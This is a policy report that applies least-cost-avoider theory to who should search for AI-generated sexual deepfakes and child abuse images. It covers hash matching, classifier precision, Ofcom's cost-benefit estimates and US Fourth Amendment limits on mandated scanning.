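# Who should search for AI-generated harms: the cheapest-searcher rule tested on eight cases

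## The least-cost avoider and the cost of searching

A sexual deepfake is an image or video in which software has put a real person into a sexual scene that never took place. Suppose a woman learns that strangers have posted about a hundred copies of a deepfake of her on twenty services, including social networks, pornography sites, forums and file stores. Somebody has to find the copies before anyone can delete them, which takes time and money whoever does it. The searcher could be the woman, the twenty services, the search engines that lead viewers to the pages, the company that made the software, or the man who used it.

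In the law and economics of accidents, the standard approach is to place the duty to prevent a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest total cost to society. For the hundred copies, that suggests giving the search burden (the duty to find harmful items and to pay for finding them) to whoever can search most cheaply. This is attractive when the alternative is to leave the work to the victim. But a party that can check each item for almost nothing may remove so many lawful items, or miss so many harmful ones, that the total cost to society is high.

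### Coase's cattle and Calabresi's bribe

The reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) imagines a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The larger the herd, the more crops the straying cattle destroy. Coase pointed out that the harm runs both ways, because protecting the crops means less meat, though most people would say that the cattle-raiser harms the farmer and should pay. In another example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, and protecting the doctor's work means less confectionery. Coase wrote that the problem "is to avoid the more serious harm."

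Coase then asked what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a fence costs $10 and saves $30 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he builds the fence. If he is not, the farmer pays him to build it or builds it himself. The fence is built either way, and the law determines only who pays the $10. In practice bargaining does have costs, and they are prohibitive for the woman in the deepfake, who would have to make deals with twenty companies and with uploaders whose names she does not know. Nobody will make those deals, so the search burden will stay wherever the law puts it.

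Coase's two-sided view makes more sense here when applied to what a search takes away from other people. A service that searches for sexual deepfakes will also delete some lawful videos, and those losses correspond to the lost meat and confectionery in Coase's examples. The view may sound perverse when applied to the uploader, since no court would weigh the uploader's enjoyment against the victim's humiliation.

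Guido Calabresi of Yale Law School considered what should happen when bargaining fails. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he takes it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, to which he adds the cost of running the legal system. In practice, this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider" and making that party responsible. The judge and scholar Richard Posner, who criticized much else in the book, called this a "justifiably influential simplification" in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005). To identify the party, Calabresi suggested imagining that the costs fall on somebody at random, then asking whom that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe into behaving differently. With the deepfake, that would be the man who is about to post it. Once the copies are out, it would be somebody who can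 find and remove many of them at once.

Courts already had their own cost test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, a person who fails to take precautions is negligent if the burden of taking them (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). A judge or jury has to estimate all three quantities to apply the test.

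Under the test that Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (first published in English as *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*), a court has to decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court need not work out whether the accident was worth preventing.

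A party's ability to act on a risk matters as much as its knowledge of the risk. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagined a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Even with a printed warning, neither the users nor the manufacturer can tell who is vulnerable, but the manufacturer is the cheaper avoider because it can pay for research into a safer product or a test that identifies vulnerable users. If such a test already exists and the product is a cosmetic with many close substitutes, the user becomes the cheaper avoider, because once he knows he is at risk he can buy something else. The manufacturer is again the cheaper avoider if the product is the only medicine that will save the user's life. Warning people that deepfakes exist is much like putting a warning on that medicine, because a woman who hears it can do little to protect herself short of removing every photograph of herself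 from public view.

The same article gives an example that fits searching even better. An accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. Under the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will spend $50 rather than suffer the loss. The accident is prevented, but society has wasted $45. A service that leaves searching to victims, knowing they are desperate enough to do it, is in the same position as the injurer.

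### Knowing that an item is wrongful and finding where it is

Calabresi and Hirschoff noticed that the party best able to judge the costs is sometimes not the party best able to act. A court then has to compare their advantages. This situation is normal with harmful material online, because a search involves two different tasks, identifying (knowing that a given item is wrongful) and locating (finding that item or a copy of it).

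The woman can identify the video in a second because she knows she was never in that room and agreed to nothing. A moderator who watches it sees two adults having sex, as in many lawful videos, and the file contains no record of whether they consented. To find out, the moderator would have to learn who she is, contact her and believe her.

Real footage can present the same problem. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) describes the case of GirlsDoPorn, a production company whose staff lured young women with offers of modelling work and promised them that the explicit videos would not go online. The company then published the videos on Pornhub. Viewers could not have known that the women had been deceived, but the women could report it in one message, and many of them did. Pornhub left the videos up, and asked for a list of material to remove only after it learned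 of litigation against GirlsDoPorn. The victims had already identified the videos and the pages they were on, at no charge to Pornhub, but Pornhub lacked an incentive to act.

Locating copies, however, is easier for the host than for the woman. A host holds every file on its service and receives every new upload. It can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare it with the fingerprint of one already reported, a technique called hash matching. The woman can search only the pages open to her, which exclude private groups, and usually only by the words uploaders chose as titles. She has to look at the video again each time, and there may be new copies the next week.

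This division of talents has exceptions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), distinguish harms that depend on context from harms that do not. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the circumstances, so a trained stranger can identify many of them without asking the child. Whether a fake political video is deception or satire depends on how people distribute and receive it. Some victims also never learn that a video exists. They could identify it easily, but only after somebody else had located the first copy.

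Legal rules can split the two tasks in different ways. Under notice and takedown, a host must remove a particular item once someone has reported it, so the victim does both the identifying and the locating. The United States adopted such a rule for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a platform that does not know of an infringement and acts quickly on notice. Under notice and staydown, one report also obliges the host to find other copies and block new uploads, so the host takes over locating while the victim still does the identifying. The woman with a hundred copies on twenty services would have to file a hundred reports under takedown, and more whenever somebody posted the video again. Under staydown she would file twenty, or only one if the services shared the video's fingerprint.

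### What a search costs in total

The price of examining one item says little about the price of the whole search. To keep them apart, write the total cost of assigning the search to a given party as

T = F + sN + wP + hM

F is the fixed cost of being able to search, such as building a tool or learning how to look. Examining one item costs s, and N is the number of items examined. Each wrongful removal costs w, including the loss to the person whose lawful post disappears, and P is the number of wrongful removals (in Hand's formula, P is a probability). Each harmful item that the search misses does harm h, and M is the number missed. The formula is original to this report. It follows Calabresi in adding the cost of harm to the cost of preventing it, and it splits prevention into parts that differ from one searcher to another.

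The table applies it to the hundred copies. All the numbers are invented. A wrongful removal costs $50 and a missed copy does $1,000 of harm.

| | Victim searches alone | Hosts search without a report | Hosts search for copies of the file the victim reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Examining, sN | $2 × 5,000 = $10,000 | $0.001 × 10 million = $10,000 | $0.001 × 10 million = $10,000 |
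| Wrongful removals, wP | $50 × 0 = $0 | $50 × 2,000 = $100,000 | $50 × 20 = $1,000 |
| Missed copies, hM | $1,000 × 60 = $60,000 | $1,000 × 10 = $10,000 | $1,000 × 15 = $15,000 |
| Total, T | $71,000 | $140,000 | $47,000 |

Examining an item costs the hosts one two-thousandth of what it costs the victim. But when they have to guess which videos are deepfakes, their total is still almost twice hers, because they delete 2,000 lawful videos. When they can compare videos with her copy, they avoid nearly all of those mistakes. They miss a few more copies than before, since heavily edited versions no longer match, but the total falls to $47,000. The saving comes from dividing the work by ability, with the victim identifying the deepfake and the hosts searching for copies of it.

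Different numbers could change the ranking. If each missed copy did more than $2,380 of harm, hosts searching blindly would rank above the victim searching alone, and above $19,600 they would rank above even the combined arrangement. So for the most serious harms, it can be rational to accept many mistakes. Lawmakers who disagree about searching often disagree about h and w, which engineers can't measure.

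The number of victims also matters. Calabresi and Hirschoff count the cost of a precaution against all the accidents it prevents, so if a $100 device stops ten equal accidents, avoiding each one costs $10. Hosts that already compare ten million uploads with one woman's video can compare them with those of ninety-nine other women at little extra cost. If that extra cost is treated as zero, the combined search costs $17,300 per woman instead of $47,000, and most of the $17,300 is harm from copies the search misses. Victims who search separately cannot share costs this way, because each is looking for her own face.

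T leaves out the cost of enforcing whatever duty the law creates, which can be large. Spier and Van Loo cite estimates that accident victims typically receive less than fifty cents of each dollar that defendants pay. T also adds up costs without regard to who bears them.

### Platforms or somebody else

"Hosts" in the table stands for the services where the copies sit, which is where most laws and most public anger point. Paul Rosenzweig, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, thinks that this is too narrow. In *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (2024), Rosenzweig considers the whole chain of companies that bring a post to its readers, and puts six questions about them:

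- Who knows most about the risks?
- Who has better ways of avoiding them than the others have?
- Who can use that knowledge most efficiently to choose the cheaper course?
- Whose intervention would do the least social damage by restricting too much?
- Who can best induce other people to change their behaviour, where that is the cheapest remedy?
- Who can make fine adjustments, and who has only a blunt instrument?

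Web hosting companies, which rent out the computers that websites run on, are fairly well placed to search for harms because they deal directly with their customers and can learn what is on the sites. However, they would have to build a moderation system from nothing, and there are so many of them that the work would be inefficient at scale. A customer cut off by one company can also move to another, which limits the damage from a mistaken cutoff but makes a justified one less effective.

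Content delivery networks, which keep temporary copies of web pages close to readers so that the pages load quickly, are worse candidates. If a network drops a page, readers can still load the original, only more slowly, and tracking cached copies across a distributed system would be expensive. Rosenzweig concludes that actors other than social media platforms deserve a significant share of the duty, and names cloud providers, security services, search engines and web hosts as candidates. Rosenzweig also calls the present reliance on platforms "overly simplistic" and ultimately counterproductive.

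The questions are good, and several correspond to terms in the formula. The fourth and sixth are about wP. The fifth adds a factor the formula lacks, the power to make somebody else search. But Rosenzweig says outright that the data for a quantitative answer do not exist, and without them the claim that the present arrangement is counterproductive is a judgement. Posner similarly complained that *The Costs of Accidents* condemned the existing law of negligence without examining how that law worked in practice.

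For the woman's hundred copies, the qualitative answers favor different parties. A search engine has already indexed the public pages, so it can locate the copies with little effort, and it could reduce their audience on all twenty services at once by dropping the links. But the copies would remain, and only the services that hold them can both find and delete them one by one.

Spier and Van Loo, an economist and a law professor, argue for holding those services liable. They concede that in theory the least-cost avoider is the "bad actor" rather than any of the companies, because the bad actor can avoid the harm at no cost by not uploading the video. But such people are often anonymous, beyond the reach of the courts or unable to pay, and someone who will never pay for a harm has little reason to avoid it. GirlsDoPorn moved money offshore and ended in bankruptcy. A court awarded $12.8 million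 to twenty-two women, while estimates of the number of victims run to four hundred. Where the primary wrongdoer cannot pay the full damages, Spier and Van Loo would hold the platform liable for the rest.

They also make an argument about markets. A platform has some commercial reason to protect its users, because users who feel unsafe may leave. But a person in a deepfake is often a bystander who has never opened an account, so her suffering costs the platform no revenue, while the uploader brings in an audience. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, like smoke from a factory, and do not expect the market to correct it. This is the most persuasive part of the argument for this report, because it explains why a host with excellent tools for locating harmful content may leave them switched off.

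Under strict liability, the platform pays for the harm however hard it tried to prevent it, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take due care. Strict liability means courts don't have to decide what a reasonable search would have been, which is useful when the technology changes every year, but it invites more lawsuits. A weakness of negligence, analysed in Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), is that someone who takes due care and so escapes liability will continue the activity for as long as it benefits him, without counting the harm that remains. A careful host could therefore keep accepting any number of anonymous uploads. Spier and Van Loo still think a fault-based rule is adequate in typical cases, and reserve strict liability for things like child pornography, if the harm persists despite reasonable care.

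The usual argument against any such liability is that platforms will delete too much as a precaution. Spier and Van Loo use a numerical example to show how this can happen. Some content does 40 units of harm to outsiders, gives users 15 units of benefit and earns the platform 30. The benefits total 45, so society is better off with the content. A platform that must pay the full 40 will remove it, since it earns only 30. If damages equal the harm minus the users' benefit, 25 in this case, the platform keeps it. If the platform earns 10 instead of 30, the content is a net loss to society, and the same damages lead the platform to remove it.

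After FOSTA, a 2018 law, exposed platforms to claims over sex trafficking, some platforms removed all related sexual content, including lawful content, and critics said that sex workers had to find clients in more dangerous ways. Spier and Van Loo treat such chilling effects as a reason to adjust the standard of care and the damages, not as a reason for immunity. For pornography, they suggest that liability might begin only when a person shown in a video has notified the platform. Although they advocate platform liability, this suggestion is close to the third column of the table, where the victim identifies the material and the host is under pressure to act.

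The evidence on whether liability changes what companies do is mixed and comes from other industries, and none of the studies cited here measured how well a website searches for videos. Posner cites studies in which liability for negligence reduces accidents, including car accidents. Spier and Van Loo note that a well-known study of many industries found no connection between the growth of product liability suits and accident rates. On innovation, they report that manufacturers' research spending rose with liability when the risk was low or moderate and fell when it was high.

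Rosenzweig and the two advocates of platform liability, Spier and Van Loo, disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Spier and Van Loo would shift the duty from an uploader who cannot be made to pay to a platform that can. If the platform is a pornography site run from an unreachable address, the duty would, by the same reasoning, shift further, to web hosts and search engines. When the platform is a large company that holds the copies and has assets to lose, Spier and Van Loo have the better argument.

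AI adds more candidates to the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein call the least-cost avoider a useful starting point but say its identity is contested in practice. In their example, a chatbot gives plausible but false medical information to someone who relies on it. The developer, which trained the model, could have made it more cautious about medical claims. The deployer, which put the model into use, could have added warnings. A platform that carried the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Each step has a cost, and reasonable people will disagree about which is cheapest and about who ought to have prevented the wrong.

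The working paper still offers some presumptions. It leans towards developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, and towards the user for deliberate misuse. The presumption about misuse is a problem when the uploader is anonymous and has no money. Curl and Rozenshtein say elsewhere that enforcement against users depends on whether a court can identify and reach them. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest joint and several liability along the production chain, which lets a victim claim the whole sum from any responsible party.

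### Objections

Many people will dislike the entire calculation because the woman has done nothing wrong, and it would seem indecent to make her spend her evenings looking for the video even if she were the cheapest searcher. Calabresi's framework subjects the analysis to a constraint of justice, but Posner observes that the book never clearly specifies the constraint and rarely applies it. Calabresi and Hirschoff give a more useful reply. They compare Hand's rule with its reverse, under which the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than it cost. If everyone has perfect foresight, both rules prevent the same accidents, but the costs of accidents not worth preventing fall on victims under Hand's rule and on injurers under the reverse rule.

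Efficiency often leaves open who should pay, and fairness can settle that question without making the outcome less efficient. The law can require the woman in the deepfake to identify the video, because nobody else can, and still charge the cost of the search to the host or the uploader. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes that the rule depend on how the parties are related. It keeps Hand's formula for people who dealt with each other voluntarily, and for harm to third parties it proposes comparing how far the injurer and the victim each caused the harm. The woman had no dealings with anyone involved and did nothing to cause the harm.

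A second difficulty is that the theory assumes a single avoider, when several people may have to take care. The victim's report has no effect if the host ignores it, and the host's matching tool cannot match a file until somebody reports it. Posner made a related criticism of Calabresi, who wrote as if an accident case had only two sides. Someone hurt by a drunk driver whose tyres were also defective would sue both the driver and the manufacturer.

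This objection is factually correct, and the principle can accommodate it. The cheapest avoider can be identified separately for each task, as in the table, and the law can hold more than one party responsible. But the law must give each party a reason to do its part. Calabresi and Hirschoff warn that if the injurer always pays, a victim who could have prevented the accident more cheaply may not bother to. That is very unlikely with the woman, because no payment would restore her to where she was. A film company might not bother if its losses are purely financial.

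The objection with the most history concerns liability that depends on knowledge. In 1991 a federal court in New York heard Cubby v. CompuServe, a claim over defamatory statements in an online forum. The court compared CompuServe to a library that carries a vast number of publications without editing them, and held that a company with no reason to know of the statements was not liable. Four years later a New York state court decided Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, a claim over an anonymous user's posts accusing an investment bank of dishonesty. Because Prodigy moderated its boards to offer a family-oriented service, the court treated it as a newspaper and found it liable. The two rulings left a company that looked for bad posts more exposed to liability than one that did not.

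Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an internet service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted. One stated purpose was to remove disincentives to develop and use filtering technology. The section ended the liability that came from searching, but for most kinds of harm it also ended liability for knowing about the material and doing nothing, which is how Pornhub could receive the women's requests and leave the videos up.

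To avoid the dilemma, Spier and Van Loo would have courts ask what a platform is technically and financially capable of preventing. Judges in the early cases looked at whether a platform had moderated in the past, so doing nothing became a defence. The proposed test would remove that defence, because a company that chooses not to look for harm is no less capable of preventing it.

Notice rules are another way to address this problem, because a report gives the host knowledge whether it wants it or not. US copyright law goes slightly further. In a case against YouTube, an appeals court held that a platform which suspects an infringement and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing. But a report about one file doesn't identify the other ninety-nine, and if liability requires knowledge of the particular item, as a US court held for counterfeit goods in Tiffany v. eBay, the host has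 a reason not to look for them. A staydown duty removes that reason by making failure to search a breach. It also gives the host a new reason to match loosely and delete whatever looks similar, which harms people whose lawful videos are removed.

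## Child abuse images: matching known files and detecting new ones

Hosts already do much of the searching for sexual images of children, and hardly anyone argues that the victim should do it instead. Nobody can expect a child to search websites for pictures of her own abuse, and in many countries an adult who searched on her behalf would risk committing a crime. Her report is useful but not essential, because trained strangers can identify most such images.

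Usually, a small number of analysts identify the images, and hosts find copies by hash matching. This works well for images that an analyst has already seen, but generative AI makes it less effective because anyone with a suitable model can make new ones.

### From one confirmed image to many matches

The process starts with a person looking at a picture, in Britain often an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images and works to get them taken down. The American counterpart is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives companies' reports through its CyberTipline. Once the analyst confirms that the image is illegal, software computes a hash of it and adds the hash to a list. Nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, so the charity can share the list with companies without sharing the images.

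A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes the picture or saves it at lower quality. The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009.

To compute a very simple perceptual hash, software shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving a string of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, it counts the places where their digits differ. An exact copy differs in none. A resized copy might differ in two or three, because the broad pattern of light and dark survives, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. PhotoDNA and its competitors use longer and more elaborate hashes, but they too measure how far apart two hashes are.

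The service then chooses a threshold, say five places. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes its hash, measures the distance to every hash on the list, and treats anything within the threshold as a match. StopNCII, a service for adults whose intimate images are circulating, uses the same technique.

The last step is human review, and practice varies. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), which contains the British regulator's first safety codes, recommends that moderators check an appropriate proportion of the matches, and some companies check all of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which covers messaging services, requires a person to confirm new material before the company reports it, but does not require this for a match with an image already on a list.

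Light edits leave most of the hash's digits unchanged, so the service usually still recognises the copy. Heavier edits change more digits, and once the distance passes the threshold, the service misses the copy. How much editing that takes depends on the hash and the threshold. Ofcom doesn't estimate the share of edited copies that are missed, but it expects companies to review the technology's performance and adjust its settings at least every six months.

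### How rare errors add up

A looser threshold catches more edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures. If the digits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, the chance that two such pictures differed in ten or fewer of their 64 digits would be about one in 100 million. This is because about 184 billion of the 2^64 possible strings lie within ten changes of any given string.

The service compares each upload with the whole list, which raises the chance of a false match. If the list holds a million hashes, a harmless picture has about a 1% chance of matching at least one of them. The table shows what happens when a service receives ten billion uploads, of which 10,000 are copies of listed images. The numbers of copies found are invented, and the numbers of lawful files flagged follow from the coin-toss assumption.

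| Threshold | Listed copies found | Lawful files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 places | 8,000 | 24 | 99.7% |
| 5 places | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 10 places | 9,500 | 100 million | 0.01% |

The last column is the precision of the search. Its recall is the share of the 10,000 copies that it finds, which runs from 80% to 95%. In the middle row, the tool wrongly flags only one lawful upload in 2.2 million, and yet a third of its flags are wrong. The reason is that the abuse images are rare too, at one upload in a million. If p is the share of uploads that are copies of listed images, r the recall and f the share of lawful uploads that the tool flags by mistake, then

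precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Most flags are wrong whenever f is larger than rp, however small f may look.

Real photographs are not as random as coin tosses. Thousands of people photograph a dark figure against a bright sky, and such similarities make accidental matches more common, while the longer hashes in commercial use make them far less common. The table therefore can't be used to judge the accuracy of PhotoDNA. But the formula holds for any tool, and it shows why the public can learn very little from a company's claim of 99.9% accuracy unless the company also says how many files it scans and how many of them are illegal.

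Human review reduces the harm done by false alarms. If a picture of a sunset is flagged by mistake, a moderator can dismiss it in a second or two. Without review, the person who uploaded it may lose their account and be reported to the police. In the earlier formula, review raises the cost of examining (sN) to lower the cost of wrongful removals (wP), which is nearly always worthwhile for an accusation this serious.

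### What matching costs a service and what it saves

An annex to Ofcom's statement estimates the costs and benefits of hash matching for three imaginary services. The middle one has 700,000 monthly users in Britain and a high risk of abuse images. Building its system would cost between £17,000 and £339,000. The low figure assumes about two months' work by a software engineer and a similar amount of time from lawyers, product managers and other professionals. This is realistic if the company connects to a ready-made tool. The high figure assumes eighteen months of such work at double the median wage.

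Running the system costs a further £33,000 to £150,000 a year. Maintenance accounts for £4,000 to £85,000 of this and moderators for £18,000 to £55,000. The remaining £10,000 or so pays for software, hardware and access to hash lists. Ofcom estimated the moderators' time using figures from two companies. One, which already matched hashes, made about 0.0004 reports per user, or 311 a year for a service of this size. The other employed roughly one moderator for every 500 reports, including time spent on false matches. The imaginary service therefore needs about 0.7 of a moderator.

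On the benefit side, Ofcom counts children whom the police protect from in-person sexual abuse. It expects the service's matching of public content to produce 32 reports a year with enough evidence for the police to act on. Past figures suggest that the police protect about one child for every ten such reports, or roughly three a year. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has estimated the economic and social cost of such abuse at £107,731 per victim in 2023 prices. The annual benefit comes to £314,000.

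The other two services are a small file-sharing site with a high risk and a large service with a medium risk.

| | File-sharing site, 70,000 users | High-risk service, 700,000 users | Medium-risk service, 7 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, once | £17,000 to £339,000 | £17,000 to £339,000 | £17,000 to £339,000 |
| Running, per year | £8,000 to £91,000 | £33,000 to £150,000 | £118,000 to £224,000 |
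| Benefit, per year | £72,000 | £314,000 | £692,000 |
| Cost over ten years | £73,000 to £997,000 | £262,000 to £1,433,000 | £883,000 to £1,971,000 |
| Benefit over ten years | £527,000 | £2,826,000 | £6,224,000 |
| Benefit per £1 of cost | £0.50 to £7.20 | £2.00 to £10.80 | £3.20 to £7.10 |

The ten-year rows need a small correction because Ofcom seems not to have discounted the benefits for the two larger services. Ofcom says that it discounts future sums by 3.5% a year, and the costs fit that rate, but these benefits are nine times the annual benefit. Discounting them in the same way as the costs would reduce them to about £2.3 million and £5.1 million. The service with 700,000 users would then return between £1.60 and £8.80 for each £1 spent, so its benefits would still exceed its costs.

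The figure of one child per ten reports is weaker. It rests on an industry expert's estimate that between 30% and 50% of arrests and child protections in Britain depend on reports from hash matching. It also assumes that each additional report is worth as much as the average past report, although the police have limited time and may already be following up the best leads. Still, the benefits could cover the costs even if the figure were much too high. On Ofcom's method, the service with 700,000 users would break even at the top of the cost range if its reports protected just under two children a year instead of three, and at the bottom of the range if they protected one child every three years.

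Ofcom also left out several benefits because nobody has put a price on them, and including them would raise the total. Victims suffer less when fewer people share pictures of their abuse. Fewer people also come across the images by accident. In an Ofcom survey, 3% of adults and 5% of children said this had happened to them in the past year. And when investigators find a known image in somebody's storage, they often find unknown ones with it, which can lead them to other children.

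The omissions matter most for small services. Building the system costs at least £17,000 however few users a service has, which comes to 24 pence per user on the smallest service and about a quarter of a penny on the largest. At the top of the cost range, the small file-sharing site's costs over ten years exceed the benefits Ofcom could count by £470,000, so the omitted benefits would have to be worth at least that much to justify the expense.

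Ofcom seems right that such a small company is very unlikely to face the highest costs. IWF membership can start at £1,000 a year, which covers its hash list and matching software such as PhotoDNA. Some charities also help small companies set up matching cheaply. The Integrity Institute, responding to Ofcom's consultation, was more worried about the reporting and legal work that follows a match, which cheap software does not remove.

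Much of the material is also on small file-sharing sites. Law enforcement agencies and charities have found that some of these sites do no matching and hold far more abuse images than the company on which Ofcom based its model. Ofcom first proposed to exempt file-sharing services with fewer than 70,000 users, but it dropped the exemption for high-risk services, partly because offenders could move to exempt sites.

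None of the annex's £314,000 reaches the company that pays for the system, so a company that looks only at its own accounts may decline to build it even where society would gain ten times the cost. This is the externality that Spier and Van Loo describe. The annex also leaves out nearly all the harm that a search does to lawful users. It counts the time moderators spend on false matches, but puts no price on a closed account or a mistaken report to the police. That omission is probably small for matching against a carefully checked list, with people reviewing the results, but it would be much larger for tools that have to guess.

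### Why American law does not order a search

In the United States, a company that finds apparent child abuse images must report them to NCMEC, but the law does not require it to look for them, even though matching known files costs little. This is largely because the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

The Fourth Amendment normally restricts the government, not private companies, so a company that chooses to scan its users' files does not violate it. But if the government requires the scan, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The scan then becomes a warrantless government search of every user's files, and the court may exclude the evidence it produced, which could cause the case against the person who posted the images to fail.

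Riana Pfefferkorn, who has researched how platforms report these images, thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made this mistake. The FTC and Utah accused Aylo, which runs Pornhub, of deceiving users by hosting thousands of abuse images and non-consensual videos that it claimed to forbid. In a settlement that a federal judge approved on September 8, 2025, Aylo agreed to pay $5 million, with another $10 million due if it breaks the terms, and to make extensive changes to keep such material off its sites. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Pfefferkorn argues that the order gives a defence to the people Aylo's monitoring catches, because the government now requires monitoring that used to be voluntary.

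The FTC could answer that the order is meant to get the images off the site, and they come off whether or not a court later admits them as evidence. The order also binds only one company, and prosecutors may have other evidence against an uploader. The FTC could add that Aylo consented, but that answer is not very strong, since Aylo consented in order to end a government action and must pay $10 million if it stops complying. Pfefferkorn wrote a week after the judge approved the order, so the article is a forecast of what courts will do. Its headline, that offenders "will walk free", overstates its argument, which is that convictions will become harder.

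The legal danger still seems real enough to explain why American officials have been reluctant to order searches. It also makes the least-cost avoider harder to identify. The host can still locate copies most cheaply, but what its search achieves depends on whether the search was voluntary. An order makes more hosts search but lowers the chance of convicting the people they find. A voluntary system has the opposite weakness, because companies can choose not to search and so have nothing to report.

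### Images that are on no list

Matching works only when the same image exists in more than one copy. If an analyst confirms one of a hundred copies, hosts can find up to 99 more, but if there is only one copy, matching finds nothing. Listing abuse images used to be worthwhile because offenders shared the same ones for years. Someone with an image generator can make a new picture for every recipient, and can make it from an ordinary photograph of a real child.

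The IWF's figures show fast growth from a low base. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) counts 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and places 65% of them in the most extreme category under British law. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, slightly more than the sum of the two separate counts for that year.

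These figures count what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts looked. They are still small compared with the rest of the IWF's work. Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images in 2025, up from 291,730 the year before, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The earlier figures cannot be expressed as a percentage of these reports, because a report can cover more than one image.

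Children can also report sexual images of themselves, through the British service Report Remove. In 2026 it received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed somebody had faked or altered. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which relays an article in The Guardian, notes that this already exceeds the 397 reports in all of 2025. In these cases the victim identifies the image, much like the woman with the deepfake.

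The American numbers are far larger and harder to interpret. In 2025, NCMEC's CyberTipline received more than 400,000 reports with some connection to generative AI, up from 4,700 in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that these are tips, not separate images or victims, and that many do not establish what part AI played. The 85-fold rise could reflect changes in what companies report as well as in what people make.

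To find an image that is on no list, a host needs a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a new picture belongs to the same category. The classifier gives each picture a score, and the host flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a critique of Ofcom's draft rules from the Society for Computers and Law, explains why this choice is difficult. A tool that catches more target content usually produces more false positives, and a tool that sees only the post and some data from the platform lacks the context that often separates guilt from innocence.

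The objection about context is weaker for abuse images than for fraud or threats, because no context makes a picture of child rape lawful. But a classifier may still have to make hard distinctions, such as between a nineteen-year-old woman and a seventeen-year-old girl, or between an abuser's photograph and one that a parent took to show a doctor a rash. These errors differ from accidental hash matches because a human moderator may also find the picture hard to judge.

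Classifiers do much worse than hashes under the base-rate formula. Suppose that the ten billion uploads include 10,000 new abuse images, and that a classifier finds 9,000 of them while wrongly flagging one lawful picture in 10,000. It would flag a million lawful pictures, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful picture in 1.1 million. These numbers are invented, but a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for most image-recognition tasks.

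Reviewing a million pictures at thirty seconds each takes about 8,300 hours, which costs roughly £167,000 at £20 an hour, Ofcom's lower estimate for a moderator. A large platform can afford that. The greater harm would be to its users, because strangers would look at a million lawful pictures that software had classified as sexual, many of them showing people's own bodies or their children. So low precision does not rule out a classifier, but the reviewers' salaries are a poor measure of the search's total burden.

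### Britain's decision to look for new images

On November 16, 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. It also extended hash matching to more services, made clear that pornography sites that host users' uploads should use it, and recommended hash matching for terrorist content. The new measures need Parliament's approval and could take effect in February 2027.

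*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the duty to look for new abuse images applies to large platforms, and only to content that users share publicly. Companies are not exempt merely because compliance would be expensive or require them to redesign a service, but the rules do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it was highly confident only in the tools for detecting abuse images.

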